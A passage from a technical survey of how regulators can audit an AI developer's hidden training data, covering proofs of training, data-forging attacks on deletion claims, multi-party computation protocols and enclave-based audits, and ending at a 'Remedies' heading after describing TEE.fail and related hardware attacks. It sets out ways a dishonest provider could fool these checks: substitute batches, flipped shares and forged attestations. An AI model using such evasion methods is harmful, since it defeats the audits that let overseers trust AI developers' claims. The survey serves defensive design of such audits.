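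They also tried to defeat the sketch of a model with 100 million parameters. They adjusted the model's weights to change its behaviour on one set of texts without changing the sketch or the model's behaviour on another set. The sketch detected every modified model they reported. In a separate test, changes small enough to escape detection had almost no effect on the model's output.

### What a 1% check rate catches

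Suppose the program checks each update independently with a probability of 1%, and a check always exposes a false update. The chance that *k* false updates all escape is 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>:

| False updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

As with sampled zero-knowledge proofs, a developer does best to put all 500 benchmark questions into one update. At 100 tokens each, the questions would fill only about a tenth of one batch in the GPT-2 experiment described above.

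Liu and Sharma allow one attempt for each one-time number and treat an abandoned run as a failure, so that a provider can't secretly discard failed runs until one passes.

Their formal guarantee is far weaker than the figures in the table, because it also covers a provider that alters only the weights, leaves the optimiser state correct, and balances the changes so that the sketch stays the same. A check samples one weight, so it exposes the change only if that weight was altered. Suppose the narrowest sketch has 20 columns and the model has 2 billion weights. The proof guarantees that at least 21 weights differ, so the guaranteed chance of catching one such update is 1% × 21 / 2 billion, or about 1 in 10 billion.

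Ordinary training on an undeclared batch is easier to catch. With an optimiser such as Adam, it changes the optimiser state as well as the weights, and the attestation program compares that state in full. The 1% figure is reasonable for this case, provided the program does what it is claimed to do.

### Why exclusion claims are hard

A successful replay shows that the logged data could have produced the logged weights. Other data might have produced the same weights. Take the one-weight model from the previous section, which predicts *w* × *x*, with the weight at 3 and a learning rate of one tenth. Two different records give it the same gradient:

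```
record (2, 10):    (3 × 2 - 10) × 2 = -8
record (1, 11):    (3 × 1 - 11) × 1 = -8
```

Training on either record moves the weight from 3 to 3.8, so if the provider trained on the first but logged the second, a replay of that step would still match exactly.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines what this means for deletion claims. European privacy law lets people withdraw their data, and the straightforward way to remove a record from a model is to train again without it. A company could instead keep the old model and present a log in which other records replace the withdrawn one. If the replacements give nearly the same gradients, every step passes the replay, although the company has removed nothing from the model.

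Large batches make such replacements easier to find, because a training step uses the average gradient over its batch. Suppose the gradients of single records have a total variance of *σ*² around their mean. The chance that the average over *b* random records lies at least *ε* from that mean is at most

```
σ² / (b × ε²)
```

Doubling the batch size halves this bound, so two large batches drawn from the same source tend to produce nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues prove that with large enough batches and an unlimited supply of similar data, a provider can find a replacement batch that reproduces an update to within any tolerance above zero. In a test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they used batches of 1,000 images and found replacements that reproduced the updated weights to within about one millionth.

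They conclude that a company cannot use either the finished weights or a training log to prove that a record was absent from the training data. It can at most show that it followed a particular procedure, and only if it designed that procedure so that outsiders could check it.

### Replies to the substitution argument

Whether a replacement passes depends on how much error the auditor tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest reruns vary on several kinds of network, trained on tables, images and text. Existing substitution methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so an auditor who tolerates only ordinary hardware noise would reject them. Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued for no tolerance at all, since the same software on the same hardware should give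 the same result. Suliman and colleagues consider that realistic only when the auditor has access to the original setup.

A replacement must also be a valid record. In the example above, suppose *x* must be a whole number and *y* a rating from 0 to 10. The record (1, 11) is then invalid, and no other valid record gives a gradient of −8. Real batches contain far more numbers, so there are far more combinations to try, but pixels and labels also have fixed ranges. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid batch with exactly the same gradient may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

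*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable replacements are. Under certain conditions, for a record described by *d* numbers and a tolerance *ε*, the volume of the set of replacements shrinks at least as fast as *ε*<sup>(*d*−*r*)/2</sup>, where *r* depends on the model and is 2 for linear regression. With *d* = 100, the exponent is 49, so halving the tolerance cuts this bound by a factor of about 560 trillion. Someone who drew records at random would almost never find a suitable replacement.

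Rare replacements still exist, though, and a dishonest provider would search for one. Dixit and colleagues expect them to look unlike natural data, so statistical tests could pick them out. An auditor who can't read the data would need the provider to run those tests and prove that the results are correct.

These replies make substitution look much harder than it did in 2021, but they don't show that it is impossible. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for zero-knowledge proofs of deletion, still treats it as a threat to design against. It distinguishes exact forgery, where the replacement gives the same gradient, from approximate forgery, where the gradient differs slightly.

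A provider that commits to its data before training has much less opportunity to tailor records to the weights, because it must choose the records before it knows what the weights will be. Choi and colleagues strengthen this check by deriving the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. If the provider later swaps a single record, the hash changes and the declared order no longer matches the checkpoints. Training Witnesses commits each batch to the log before the update.

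Duplicates remain a problem even if the log is perfect. If two patients have identical records, a provider that trained on one can prove that it never used the other. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a castle from borrowed toy bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone.

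## Audits by multi-party computation

Someone has to see a training step's data to replay it, and the provider has to see a predicate to prove its answer. The regulator with 500 secret benchmark questions needs a method that hides the training data from the regulator and the questions from the provider. In multi-party computation (MPC), several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output.

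### Computing with shares

Many MPC protocols use additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking shares that add up to it. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 100, and two data suppliers want to know how many dangerous records they hold in total. Supplier A has 37 and supplier B has 25:

```
A splits 37 into 81 and 56    (81 + 56 = 137, which wraps to 37)
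B splits 25 into 35 and 90    (35 + 90 = 125, which wraps to 25)
A sends 56 to B, and B sends 90 to A

A adds the shares it holds:   81 + 90 = 171, which wraps to 71
B adds the shares it holds:   35 + 56 = 91
They add the two results:     71 + 91 = 162, which wraps to 62
```

A chose 81 at random, so B learns nothing about A's number from the 56 it receives. But A can subtract its own 37 from the total, 62, and learn that B's number is 25. MPC hides everything except the output, so the parties have to choose an output that is safe to reveal. Here, the output could be just whether the total exceeds 50.

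Each party can add shares, or multiply them by a public number, without sending any messages. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. If *x* = *x1* + *x2* and *y* = *y1* + *y2*, the product includes *x1* × *y2*, and different parties hold those two factors, so they have to exchange masked messages for every such multiplication. Comparisons take even more messages, because the parties first have to break the numbers into bits. Neural networks need enormous numbers of both operations, so network traffic is often the main bottleneck.

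### Parties that cheat

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages, while a malicious party may do anything. In the sum above, B could add 10 to its final share, and A would accept 72 as the total. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trick in a pass-or-fail audit. The provider and the auditor each hold a share of the one-bit answer. A provider that knows its data will fail can flip its share, which turns the fail into a pass. A protocol that assumes semi-honest parties is therefore of little use for an audit if it runs directly between the provider and the auditor.

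Maliciously secure protocols prevent this by giving every secret number a tag computed with a key that no single party knows. A party that changes its share can't adjust the tag to match, so the others notice. Duddu and colleagues considered such protocols too resource-intensive and instead used two outside servers run by separate companies. The provider gives each server one share of its data and takes no further part. The protocol can then be semi-honest, but the two servers could read all the data if they colluded.

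The number of parties also affects the running time. Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) timed a check in *HOLMES* that values lay within a permitted range, using general-purpose MPC that stays secure even if all parties but one cheat. With 100,000 records per party, the check took 35 seconds for two parties and 43 minutes for ten, which is 73 times as long for five times as many records.

### Counting hidden questions in a hidden corpus

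A protocol called private set intersection can tell the regulator how many of its questions occur in the developer's corpus. A well-known version that reveals only the count works like this:

1. Both parties use a public hash function to turn their pieces of text into numbers.
2. The regulator raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a* and sends the results.
3. The developer raises them to its own secret power *b*, shuffles them and returns them.
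4. The developer also raises its corpus numbers to the power *b* and sends them in random order.
5. The regulator raises these corpus values to the power *a* and counts how many of the results also appear in the list from step 3.

The order of the two powers makes no difference, so a text that both parties hold ends up as the same value in both lists. As a toy example, let the arithmetic wrap around at 23, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. The regulator's two questions hash to 2 and 3, and the three corpus texts hash to 3, 6 and 9:

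```
regulator sends       2^3, 3^3             = 8, 4
developer returns     4^5, 8^5             = 12, 16
developer sends       3^5, 6^5, 9^5        = 13, 2, 8
regulator computes    13^3, 2^3, 8^3       = 12, 8, 6
```

The value 12 is in both the second list and the last, so one question is in the corpus. The regulator can't tell which one, because the developer shuffled the list. Real protocols use about 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, and nobody knows a feasible way to work out the secret powers from the values exchanged. The regulator also learns the size of the developer's set, and the developer learns how many items the regulator sent.

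Since questions may appear inside longer documents, the two sets would have to contain short runs of tokens, such as the 13-token runs used in ordinary contamination checks. A 100-token question has 88 such runs, so 88 matching runs could mean that one question was copied in full or that 88 questions each contain a stock phrase. The regulator can avoid this ambiguity by submitting one distinctive run per question.

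A corpus of 10 trillion tokens has about 10 trillion runs. The developer would have to send 32 bytes for each run, or 320 terabytes in total. If one processor core computes 20,000 powers a second, each side needs about 16 core-years, or six days on 1,000 cores. That is a lot for a single count, but a company that can train on such a corpus could manage it.

The protocol assumes that both sides act honestly. A developer could return random values in step 3, which would give a count of zero. To catch this, the regulator could add to its questions 20 sentences from well-known web pages that any large corpus contains. The developer can't distinguish these sentences from the questions, so a count below 20 would be suspicious. The regulator could also cheat by submitting patients' names instead of benchmark questions, and the developer would not notice.

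Decoy sentences don't help if the developer enters a cleaned copy of its corpus. MPC guarantees a correct answer for whatever data a party enters, so the protocol also has to check that those data match the commitment used for training.

Like other exact matching, the protocol misses reworded questions and near-identical images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public collection of brain scans in which none of the 1,600 test images had an exact copy in the training set, but 460 (29%) had a near-identical one. Private set intersection on file hashes would have found no matches. The parties could instead compare embeddings in MPC, but 500 questions and a billion documents make 500 billion pairs, each of which needs many multiplications on secret values.

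### Uses on AI benchmarks

No published work seems to have used private set intersection to look for a hidden benchmark in a developer's training corpus. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a simpler arrangement, in which the developer runs an overlap program on its private data and a public test set, then reports the overlap for each test item, separately for the question and the reference answer. This requires no cryptography, but the test set can't be secret and everyone has to trust the developer.

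Researchers have used MPC to run a secret benchmark on a secret model. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Llama2-7B, an open language model, on 5,153 test items with a semi-honest protocol between the model's owner and the benchmark's owner. Each item took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds when one trusted machine held both the model and the benchmark. The whole test would require about 199 terabytes of traffic, or 39 gigabytes per item. At those rates, the regulator's 500 questions would take an hour and 42 minutes and require 19 terabytes of traffic.

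This kind of evaluation keeps the questions out of future training data but doesn't show whether the developer has already trained on them. It also requires both sides to know the model's architecture. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses an enclave instead of MPC for the same purpose.

### Arc: checking that the audited data are the training data

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) presents Arc, a system that stops parties from replacing their data between training and audit. It suits, for example, banks that want to train a credit model on their combined records without showing those records to each other.

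During training, each bank commits to its records. The servers that train the model in MPC commit to the result and jointly sign a receipt listing all the commitments, and the banks sign it too. When a customer receives a prediction, the receipt is extended to cover it. If the customer later requests an audit, the banks enter their records again, and the servers check these against the receipt before they run the audit. If a bank enters different records or breaks off the protocol, the servers can identify it. If they couldn't, a bank could block every audit by pretending its connection had failed.

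The obvious way to check the records is to hash them again inside MPC, but hash functions are slow to compute there. Arc treats the numbers in a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial:

```
g(t) = x_1 × t + x_2 × t^2 + ... + x_d × t^d
```

The bank commits to this polynomial before training. At the audit, the parties pick a random point *t* and compute *g*(*t*) from the shares of the newly entered data. This is fast because it involves only additions and multiplications by public numbers. The bank then has to prove that the polynomial it committed to has the same value at that point. Suppose it committed to the data (3, 5) and the random point is 2. The correct value is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. If the bank enters (3, 4) at the audit, the parties get 22 and reject the data. In practice, the bank also adds a random number, because the value 26 would reveal something about the data.

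Lycklama and colleagues compared the cost of this check with hashing inside MPC:

| Model | One pass of training in MPC | Added by Arc | Added by hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Image classifier, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Image classifier, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
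| BERT, a language model, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

These times are for three semi-honest servers on a fast local network, and the researchers extrapolated the figures for BERT. They did not attempt maliciously secure training of BERT over a long-distance network, which they considered beyond the state of the art. A customer's receipt is 720 bytes per prediction, whatever the size of the model or dataset.

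The Arc paper reports four audits. One tested whether small changes to the input would change a prediction, and another tested whether the model treated similar people alike. A third measured which training records had most influenced a prediction, and could help trace a bad prediction to the data behind it. The fourth measured which input features had most influenced a prediction. None checked for dangerous content or benchmark questions, although Arc can run other audits.

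Arc's low overhead depends on training the model in MPC, where the servers can sign the result. If a developer trains on its own chips, there are no such servers, so the receipt needs a zero-knowledge proof of training instead. The 11 minutes would then be added to the much longer time needed to generate that proof.

### Testing the make-up of a dataset

HOLMES, a system by Chang and colleagues, lets organisations check each other's data before training on it together. For example, they might check whether ages are balanced or whether two banks' customers are similar enough. Most of this work concerns one organisation's data at a time, so it doesn't require MPC. Each organisation computes its own averages and counts and proves to the others in zero knowledge that they are correct. The parties use MPC only to combine the results. A random-point check like Arc's ensures that the data used in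 the proofs is the same as the data used in MPC.

Testing several attributes at once is harder. Age, job, marital status and education together gave 37,500 possible combinations. A straightforward protocol keeps a counter for each combination and has to update all of them for every record to hide which combination the record belongs to. HOLMES keeps 200 running totals instead. For each total, a pseudorandom function assigns +1 or −1 to every combination, and each record adds the number for its own combination. These totals are enough to estimate how far the data are from the expected distribution. In the experiments, this was up to 10,000 times faster than updating every counter.

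HOLMES took 29 seconds to run a full set of tests on 82,376 marketing records split between two banks. With two to ten banks, general-purpose MPC took 77 to 264 times as long as HOLMES. HOLMES stays secure even if all the parties but one cheat. Each party must load its data before learning what the tests are, so it can't adjust the data to pass them.

The tests can miss a lot. When Chang and colleagues corrupted a simulated dataset by shifting values by one unit, the most sensitive test rejected the data once about 5% of the records had changed, and tests of the average needed about 10%. A few hundred poisoned documents in a billion would have no visible effect on such statistics. Test results can also leak information if a party repeats a test with different values.

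Duddu and colleagues wanted to check the make-up of a training set from the finished model. Their auditor trains 1,000 small models on its own data, varying the share of women, for example. It then trains a classifier to tell from a model's first-layer weights whether the share in its training data meets the requirement. On census data, this worked perfectly when the required share was 0% or 100%. When the required share was about half, and the classifier was set to wrongly accept 5% of models, it accepted only 13% of those that met the requirement.

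The researchers also tested a provider that slightly alters the first-layer weights and retrains the other layers to restore accuracy. On a dataset of citations between papers, every altered model passed. After the researchers also trained the classifier on altered models, none passed on the citation data, but up to 35% still passed for some shares in the census data. Duddu and colleagues describe the improved classifier as robust, which seems too strong given that figure.

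A cryptographic check therefore backs up the classifier. The two outside servers receive shares of the provider's data, use MPC to compute the proportion of women in the data, and then train the model in MPC on the same shares. This check always gives the right answer for the data the provider enters, but it takes a lot of computation, so the classifier screens providers first. In one version, a provider that the classifier rejects can appeal to the cryptographic check. In another, the auditor runs the check on a random sample of the providers that passed the screening.

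A provider could still give the servers a different dataset from the one it originally used. Duddu and colleagues consider this harmless, because the auditor receives a model trained on the data that the servers checked. When training runs in MPC, undeclared data has few ways to affect the model other than through the starting weights, which the provider supplies.

The classifier method can also be used to attack privacy. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) applied a similar technique to models trained jointly by several parties. One party could, for example, estimate the share of women in another party's data from fewer than 1,000 queries to the finished model, even when the training data didn't record anyone's sex. MPC can't prevent this attack, because it only queries the model, which is the output the parties agreed to reveal.

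### Auditing in MPC and training in MPC

An audit in MPC can require thousands of times less traffic than training in MPC. In the experiments of Duddu and colleagues, checking the make-up of the data used 0.01 gigabytes of traffic, while training a small network on that data used 229 to 1,438 gigabytes and took 18 to 35 minutes.

For maliciously secure training of an image classifier with eight layers, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues made a rough estimate of up to 5 petabytes of traffic. They put the cost at $450,000 in cloud fees, or 9 cents a gigabyte. The table applies that price to the other systems:

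| Computation in MPC | Traffic in gigabytes | Cost at 9 cents per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the make-up of a dataset (Duddu and colleagues) | 0.01 | Under 1 cent |
| Training a small network on it (Duddu and colleagues) | 229 to 1,438 | $21 to $129 |
| Running Llama2-7B on 5,153 test items (Rajore and colleagues) | 199,000 | $18,000 |
| Training an eight-layer image classifier (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | Up to 5,000,000 | $450,000 |

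Only the last row includes protection against malicious parties. The estimate was made in 2024 and is based on a 2021 system. Rajore and colleagues note that MPC needs less traffic every year, so newer systems may do better, but they would have to improve enormously to train a large language model. In the Arc experiments, the pass over BERT's training data covered only 2,500 examples of up to 128 tokens, each taking about three minutes. At that speed, one pass over 10 trillion tokens would take about 460,000 years for a model with only 85 million parameters.

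A large developer therefore has to train outside MPC and find other evidence that the model was trained on the corpus, such as a proof of training or a replay. It can still run the audit in MPC, provided the protocol checks the corpus against the same commitment used in that evidence.

Some questions that seem to require training in MPC can be answered approximately with less computation. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022) describes a way for a model's owner to judge whether a private dataset would improve the model before buying it. The method estimates how a small training step on the dataset would change the model's error on test data, without doing the training in MPC. The model's owner can do most of this calculation alone, which leaves one gradient and one vector multiplication for MPC. When used to rank datasets containing different amounts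 of mislabelled handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the datasets' true value. Fine-tuning in MPC for the same length of time gave correlations from 0.61 to 0.96, depending on the learning rate. These experiments used simple logistic models and assumed that both parties followed the protocol.

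## Audits inside secure hardware

Multi-party computation is slow because no party ever holds the data in readable form. An enclave is faster because it decrypts the data inside a single processor and runs ordinary code on it, isolated from the machine's other software. The processor then provides a remote attestation, a signed statement of which program ran and on which inputs. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) treats this statement as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof because it can be used to verify a property of hidden data without revealing the data. But the proof's soundness depends on the chip and its maker as well as on mathematics.

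Intel's SGX protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so they can run existing software almost unchanged. Some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, also have a protected mode and can work with such a virtual machine.

### One audit, step by step

Suppose the regulator wants to know how many of its 500 benchmark questions are in the developer's corpus. Two of the systems described below, PAL\*M and Attestable Audits, supply the steps for such an audit:

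1. The two sides agree on a counting program and publish its code. Each side builds the program and computes its hash, called the measurement.
2. The developer loads the program into an enclave, and the processor measures what it has loaded.
3. The program generates a pair of encryption keys. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key.
4. The regulator and the developer check this statement. The regulator then encrypts its questions, and the developer its corpus, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
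5. The program decrypts both, hashes them and counts the matches.
6. The processor signs a final statement containing the measurement, the two hashes, the count, and a random number that the regulator chose for this audit.

An enclave can search a developer's corpus for a regulator's questions without showing the corpus to the regulator or the questions to the developer. Private set intersection offers the same secrecy but finds only exact matches. An enclave can also run a near-duplicate search or use a language model to detect reworded questions.

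The regulator then makes five checks:

- The signature leads back to a key that the chip's maker has certified and not revoked.
- The measurement is that of the agreed program.
- The random number is the right one, so the statement is not left over from an earlier audit.
- The hash of the corpus matches the commitment that the developer published before training.
- The hash of the questions matches the questions the regulator sent.

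These checks take very little computation, however large the corpus is, and any number of auditors can repeat them. The second check fails if the developer loads a different program, and the fourth fails if the developer feeds in a cleaned copy of the corpus.

The regulator has to trust the chip's maker, which designed the enclave and certifies its keys. It also has to trust the program. Imamura points out that a measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so someone must be able to read the code and rebuild it. The most worrying assumption is that the developer, who may own the machine, cannot access the enclave's memory or keys.

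### Laminator

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) was the first general system of this kind for machine learning, and it uses SGX. One enclave runs a Python script that measures some property of a dataset, then signs the result together with the dataset's hash. The property can be anything a Python program can compute.

They measured how race and sex were distributed in two small datasets. For 2 megabytes of census records, hashing and signing added 36 milliseconds to a job of about 10 seconds, or 0.36%. For 100 megabytes of face photographs, they added 1.14 seconds to a job of 54 seconds, which they report as 2.05%. Both figures compare one enclave job with another, so they exclude any overhead from running in the enclave itself.

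A second enclave trains a model and signs a statement containing the hashes of the dataset, settings and finished model. If the dataset hash matches in both statements, the auditor knows that the model came from the data with the measured property. This covers all three links. It can also support an exclusion claim, because an auditor who reads the training program can see whether it loads anything besides the declared data. The auditor still has to check that the model customers use has the signed hash, since the provider could fine-tune it elsewhere afterwards.

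Duddu and colleagues trained a VGG-11 image classifier with 9.2 million parameters this way. Training took about five hours, including 1.2 seconds for hashing and signing. Kaizen, the zero-knowledge system described earlier, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single iteration for a similar model. Training was still slow for ten passes over 11,852 small photographs, because SGX runs on an ordinary processor rather than an AI chip.

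No program can check certain facts about a dataset, such as where it came from. For these, Laminator accepts signed certificates from outside bodies, and the auditor has to decide whether to believe them. A valid attestation of training with differential privacy would likewise confirm only that the declared code ran, not that it was correct.

### PAL\*M and data that stay on disk

Laminator keeps everything inside one enclave, which is impractical for language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a TDX virtual machine working with an H100 GPU. When the H100 is used, the auditor also checks the GPU's own attestation.

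Large datasets often don't fit in the enclave's memory, so they stay on a disk that the provider controls. If the enclave hashed the dataset once and read it again later, the provider could swap records in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it.

The order of reading causes a difficulty here. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, since the order of multiplication makes no difference. For records *d<sub>1</sub>* to *d<sub>n</sub>*, a hash function *h* and a large prime *q*, the result is

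```
h(d_1, 1) × h(d_2, 2) × ... × h(d_n, n)  mod q
```

As a toy example, let the arithmetic wrap around at 23, and suppose that three records hash to 5, 7 and 11:

```
read in the order 1, 2, 3:      5 × 7 × 11 = 385, which wraps to 17
read in the order 3, 1, 2:      11 × 5 × 7 = 385, which wraps to 17
record 2 swapped (hash 8):      5 × 8 × 11 = 440, which wraps to 3
```

The hash of each record includes its position in the dataset. Otherwise the provider could supply record 3 when the program requested record 1, and vice versa, without changing the product. It could then choose the order in which the model saw the data, which can affect what the model learns.

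The product is correct only if the program reads every record exactly once, so the method suits a full scan but not a random sample. For a sample, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. An enclave can also compute two kinds of hash over a dataset and sign a statement that both came from the same data, which would link the product to a Merkle root published before training.

They timed PAL\*M with the data in memory and on disk, comparing each job with the same job in a TDX virtual machine without PAL\*M:

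| Job | In memory: without and with PAL\*M | On disk: without and with PAL\*M | Extra time on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution check, full BookCorpus | 339.09 and 339.16 minutes | 331.73 and 576.97 minutes | 74% |
| Preprocessing, 1% of BookCorpus | 236.66 and 237.70 seconds | 236.12 and 378.62 seconds | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.60 and 401.65 minutes | 401.20 and 425.03 minutes | 5.9% |
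| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA | 268.30 and 268.81 minutes | 258.07 and 261.74 minutes | 1.4% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report the first disk overhead as 42.5%, which is its share of the total time. The check took 74% longer with PAL\*M than without it. Their summary figure of under 11% overhead for common operations covers training and similar jobs, not dataset checks.

Hashing takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record, whatever the job. That is far less time than it takes to train a model on a record, but it is significant for a simple count, which takes only about 4 milliseconds. BookCorpus is close to a worst case because its 74 million records average only about 74 bytes. A corpus of whole web pages would have far fewer records for the same amount of text.

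Even the slow version is fast compared with the other methods. At the measured rate, one machine could check a billion such records in about five and a half days. Covering a billion images with ZkAudit's copyright check would take about 9,400 machines running for a year. The two checks are very different, but no plausible adjustment for their differences would close that gap.

PAL\*M can't yet handle training a large model. The prototype used a single H100, and the model had to fit in that chip's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, including what happens if some of the machines are compromised.

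### Systems that check models, fine-tuning or code

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to test a secret model on a secret benchmark. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which publishes a signed score. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave signs each answer, so the customer can confirm it came from the model that earned the score. This helps customers detect a provider that tests one model and serves another, but it provides no evidence about the training data.

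Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an AWS Nitro enclave, which had no AI chip. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU (the type of chip that most AI models run on). They give the cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, imply a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the price of an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

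*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, which lets customers who send their own data to a company for fine-tuning check whether the company did as agreed. The company trains on its usual chips, outside any enclave, and commits to intermediate results along the way. The customer later picks some blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and an enclave reruns them. The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the weights.

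AFTune reduces the work done inside the enclave. Training a small image model entirely in an enclave took 31 times as long as normal, while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with AFTune took 18% to 36% longer than normal. However, AFTune's records took up 131 to 201 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

Jin and colleagues calculated how often sampling would catch a company that had replaced 10% of the customer's examples with poisoned ones. Rerunning a random 20% of the blocks gave a 36% chance of catching it. Rerunning only 10% of the blocks, all chosen from those where data enter the model, gave a 98% chance. Reaching 98% seems to require checking about four-fifths of those entry blocks, so this approach is less efficient than it first appears.

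Unlike an auditor of hidden data, AFTune's customer already knows the data. The same arrangement could still help with replay, where the main obstacle was that whoever reran a step had to see its records. An enclave could rerun the step and report only whether the result matched.

Imamura's October 2026 proposal is for software whose owner wants to keep the code secret. One enclave builds a program from the code and signs the hashes of both. Another runs security tests on the code and signs the results. A customer can then link the program it is using to the test results without seeing the code. The prototype ran a standard security scanner on a Python script. Imamura sketches an extension to model weights but not to datasets.

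The proposal could still help with exclusion claims, which depend on someone reading the training program. A developer may consider that program a trade secret too. An enclave could test the secret program for code that loads undeclared files, though the result would be only as reliable as the test.

Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. In a data audit, the developer could try several versions of its corpus until one passed. A commitment published before training prevents this, as long as the auditor also specifies the predicate.

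| System | What it checks | What it keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Datasets, training and finished models | Data and weights |
| PAL\*M | The same, for language models | Data and weights |
| Attestable Audits | A finished model's score on a benchmark | Weights and benchmark |
| AFTune | Fine-tuning on the customer's data, and the model's later answers | Weights |
| Attestable Audit | Source code | Source code |

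### Use outside the laboratory

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already rent out protected virtual machines with AI chips, and Chantasantitam and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, OpenAI and the browser maker Brave as evidence that AI companies are exploring them. Anthropic's work, done with Pattern Labs, was about running a finished model for customers. Schnabl and colleagues mention that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, used enclaves for evaluation in 2023, but say its system lacked generality and reproducibility. None of these examples is an audit of a developer's hidden training data.

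Blockchain networks provide the most experience with secure hardware among users who don't trust each other. Some of these networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. In 2025 these networks became the test cases for attacks on the hardware.

### When the provider owns the machine

An enclave protects data from the machine's software, but a provider that owns the machine also has physical access to it. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their analysis. They checked PAL\*M's protocol with an automated proof tool, which confirmed that a provider could not forge a result. The proof assumes that the signing key never leaves Intel's enclave.

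In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that undermine this kind of assumption. All three required physical access to the machine but only cheap equipment.

The first, Battering RAM, came from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it compromised SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with older DDR4 memory and let an attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with earlier contents. The equipment cost under $50. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness.

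A team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University broke attestation on SGX machines with DDR4 memory, using an attack called WireTap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the team obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and used it to forge statements that Intel's verification software accepted. The team demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks.

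A month later, the same team extended the work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's system still rated as trustworthy. With such a key, they could sign arbitrary SGX or TDX statements without using an enclave. They also extracted other secret keys from a virtual machine protected by the newest version of SEV-SNP. Nvidia's protection failed along with Intel's, because they could present an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own.

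Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. The test machines for both Laminator and PAL\*M had a fifth-generation Xeon.

A developer with an extracted key could therefore, without running the agreed program, sign a statement that it had found none of the 500 questions in the committed corpus. All five of the regulator's checks would pass. The developer could also read the questions after the regulator had encrypted them for the supposed enclave. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could read a user's data and return false output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

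The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring for audits, because a dishonest provider, unlike a criminal, would not have to break into a guarded data centre. The provider already has the machine, the time and a motive, and needs to compromise only one processor.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Chuang and colleagues explain that the makers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operators keep the machines physically secure. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital renting computers from a large cloud company, but in an audit the operator may be under suspicion.

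Side channels are a separate weakness, and some require no physical access. Li, Zhao and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) that an observer can learn something about the data a program is processing from its running time or the pattern in which it reads memory. Programmers can prevent this by making both independent of the data, but this usually slows the program. In PAL\*M, for example, a different way of computing the order-independent hash cut the hashing time by 47%, but its running time varies with the data, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets.

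### Remedies

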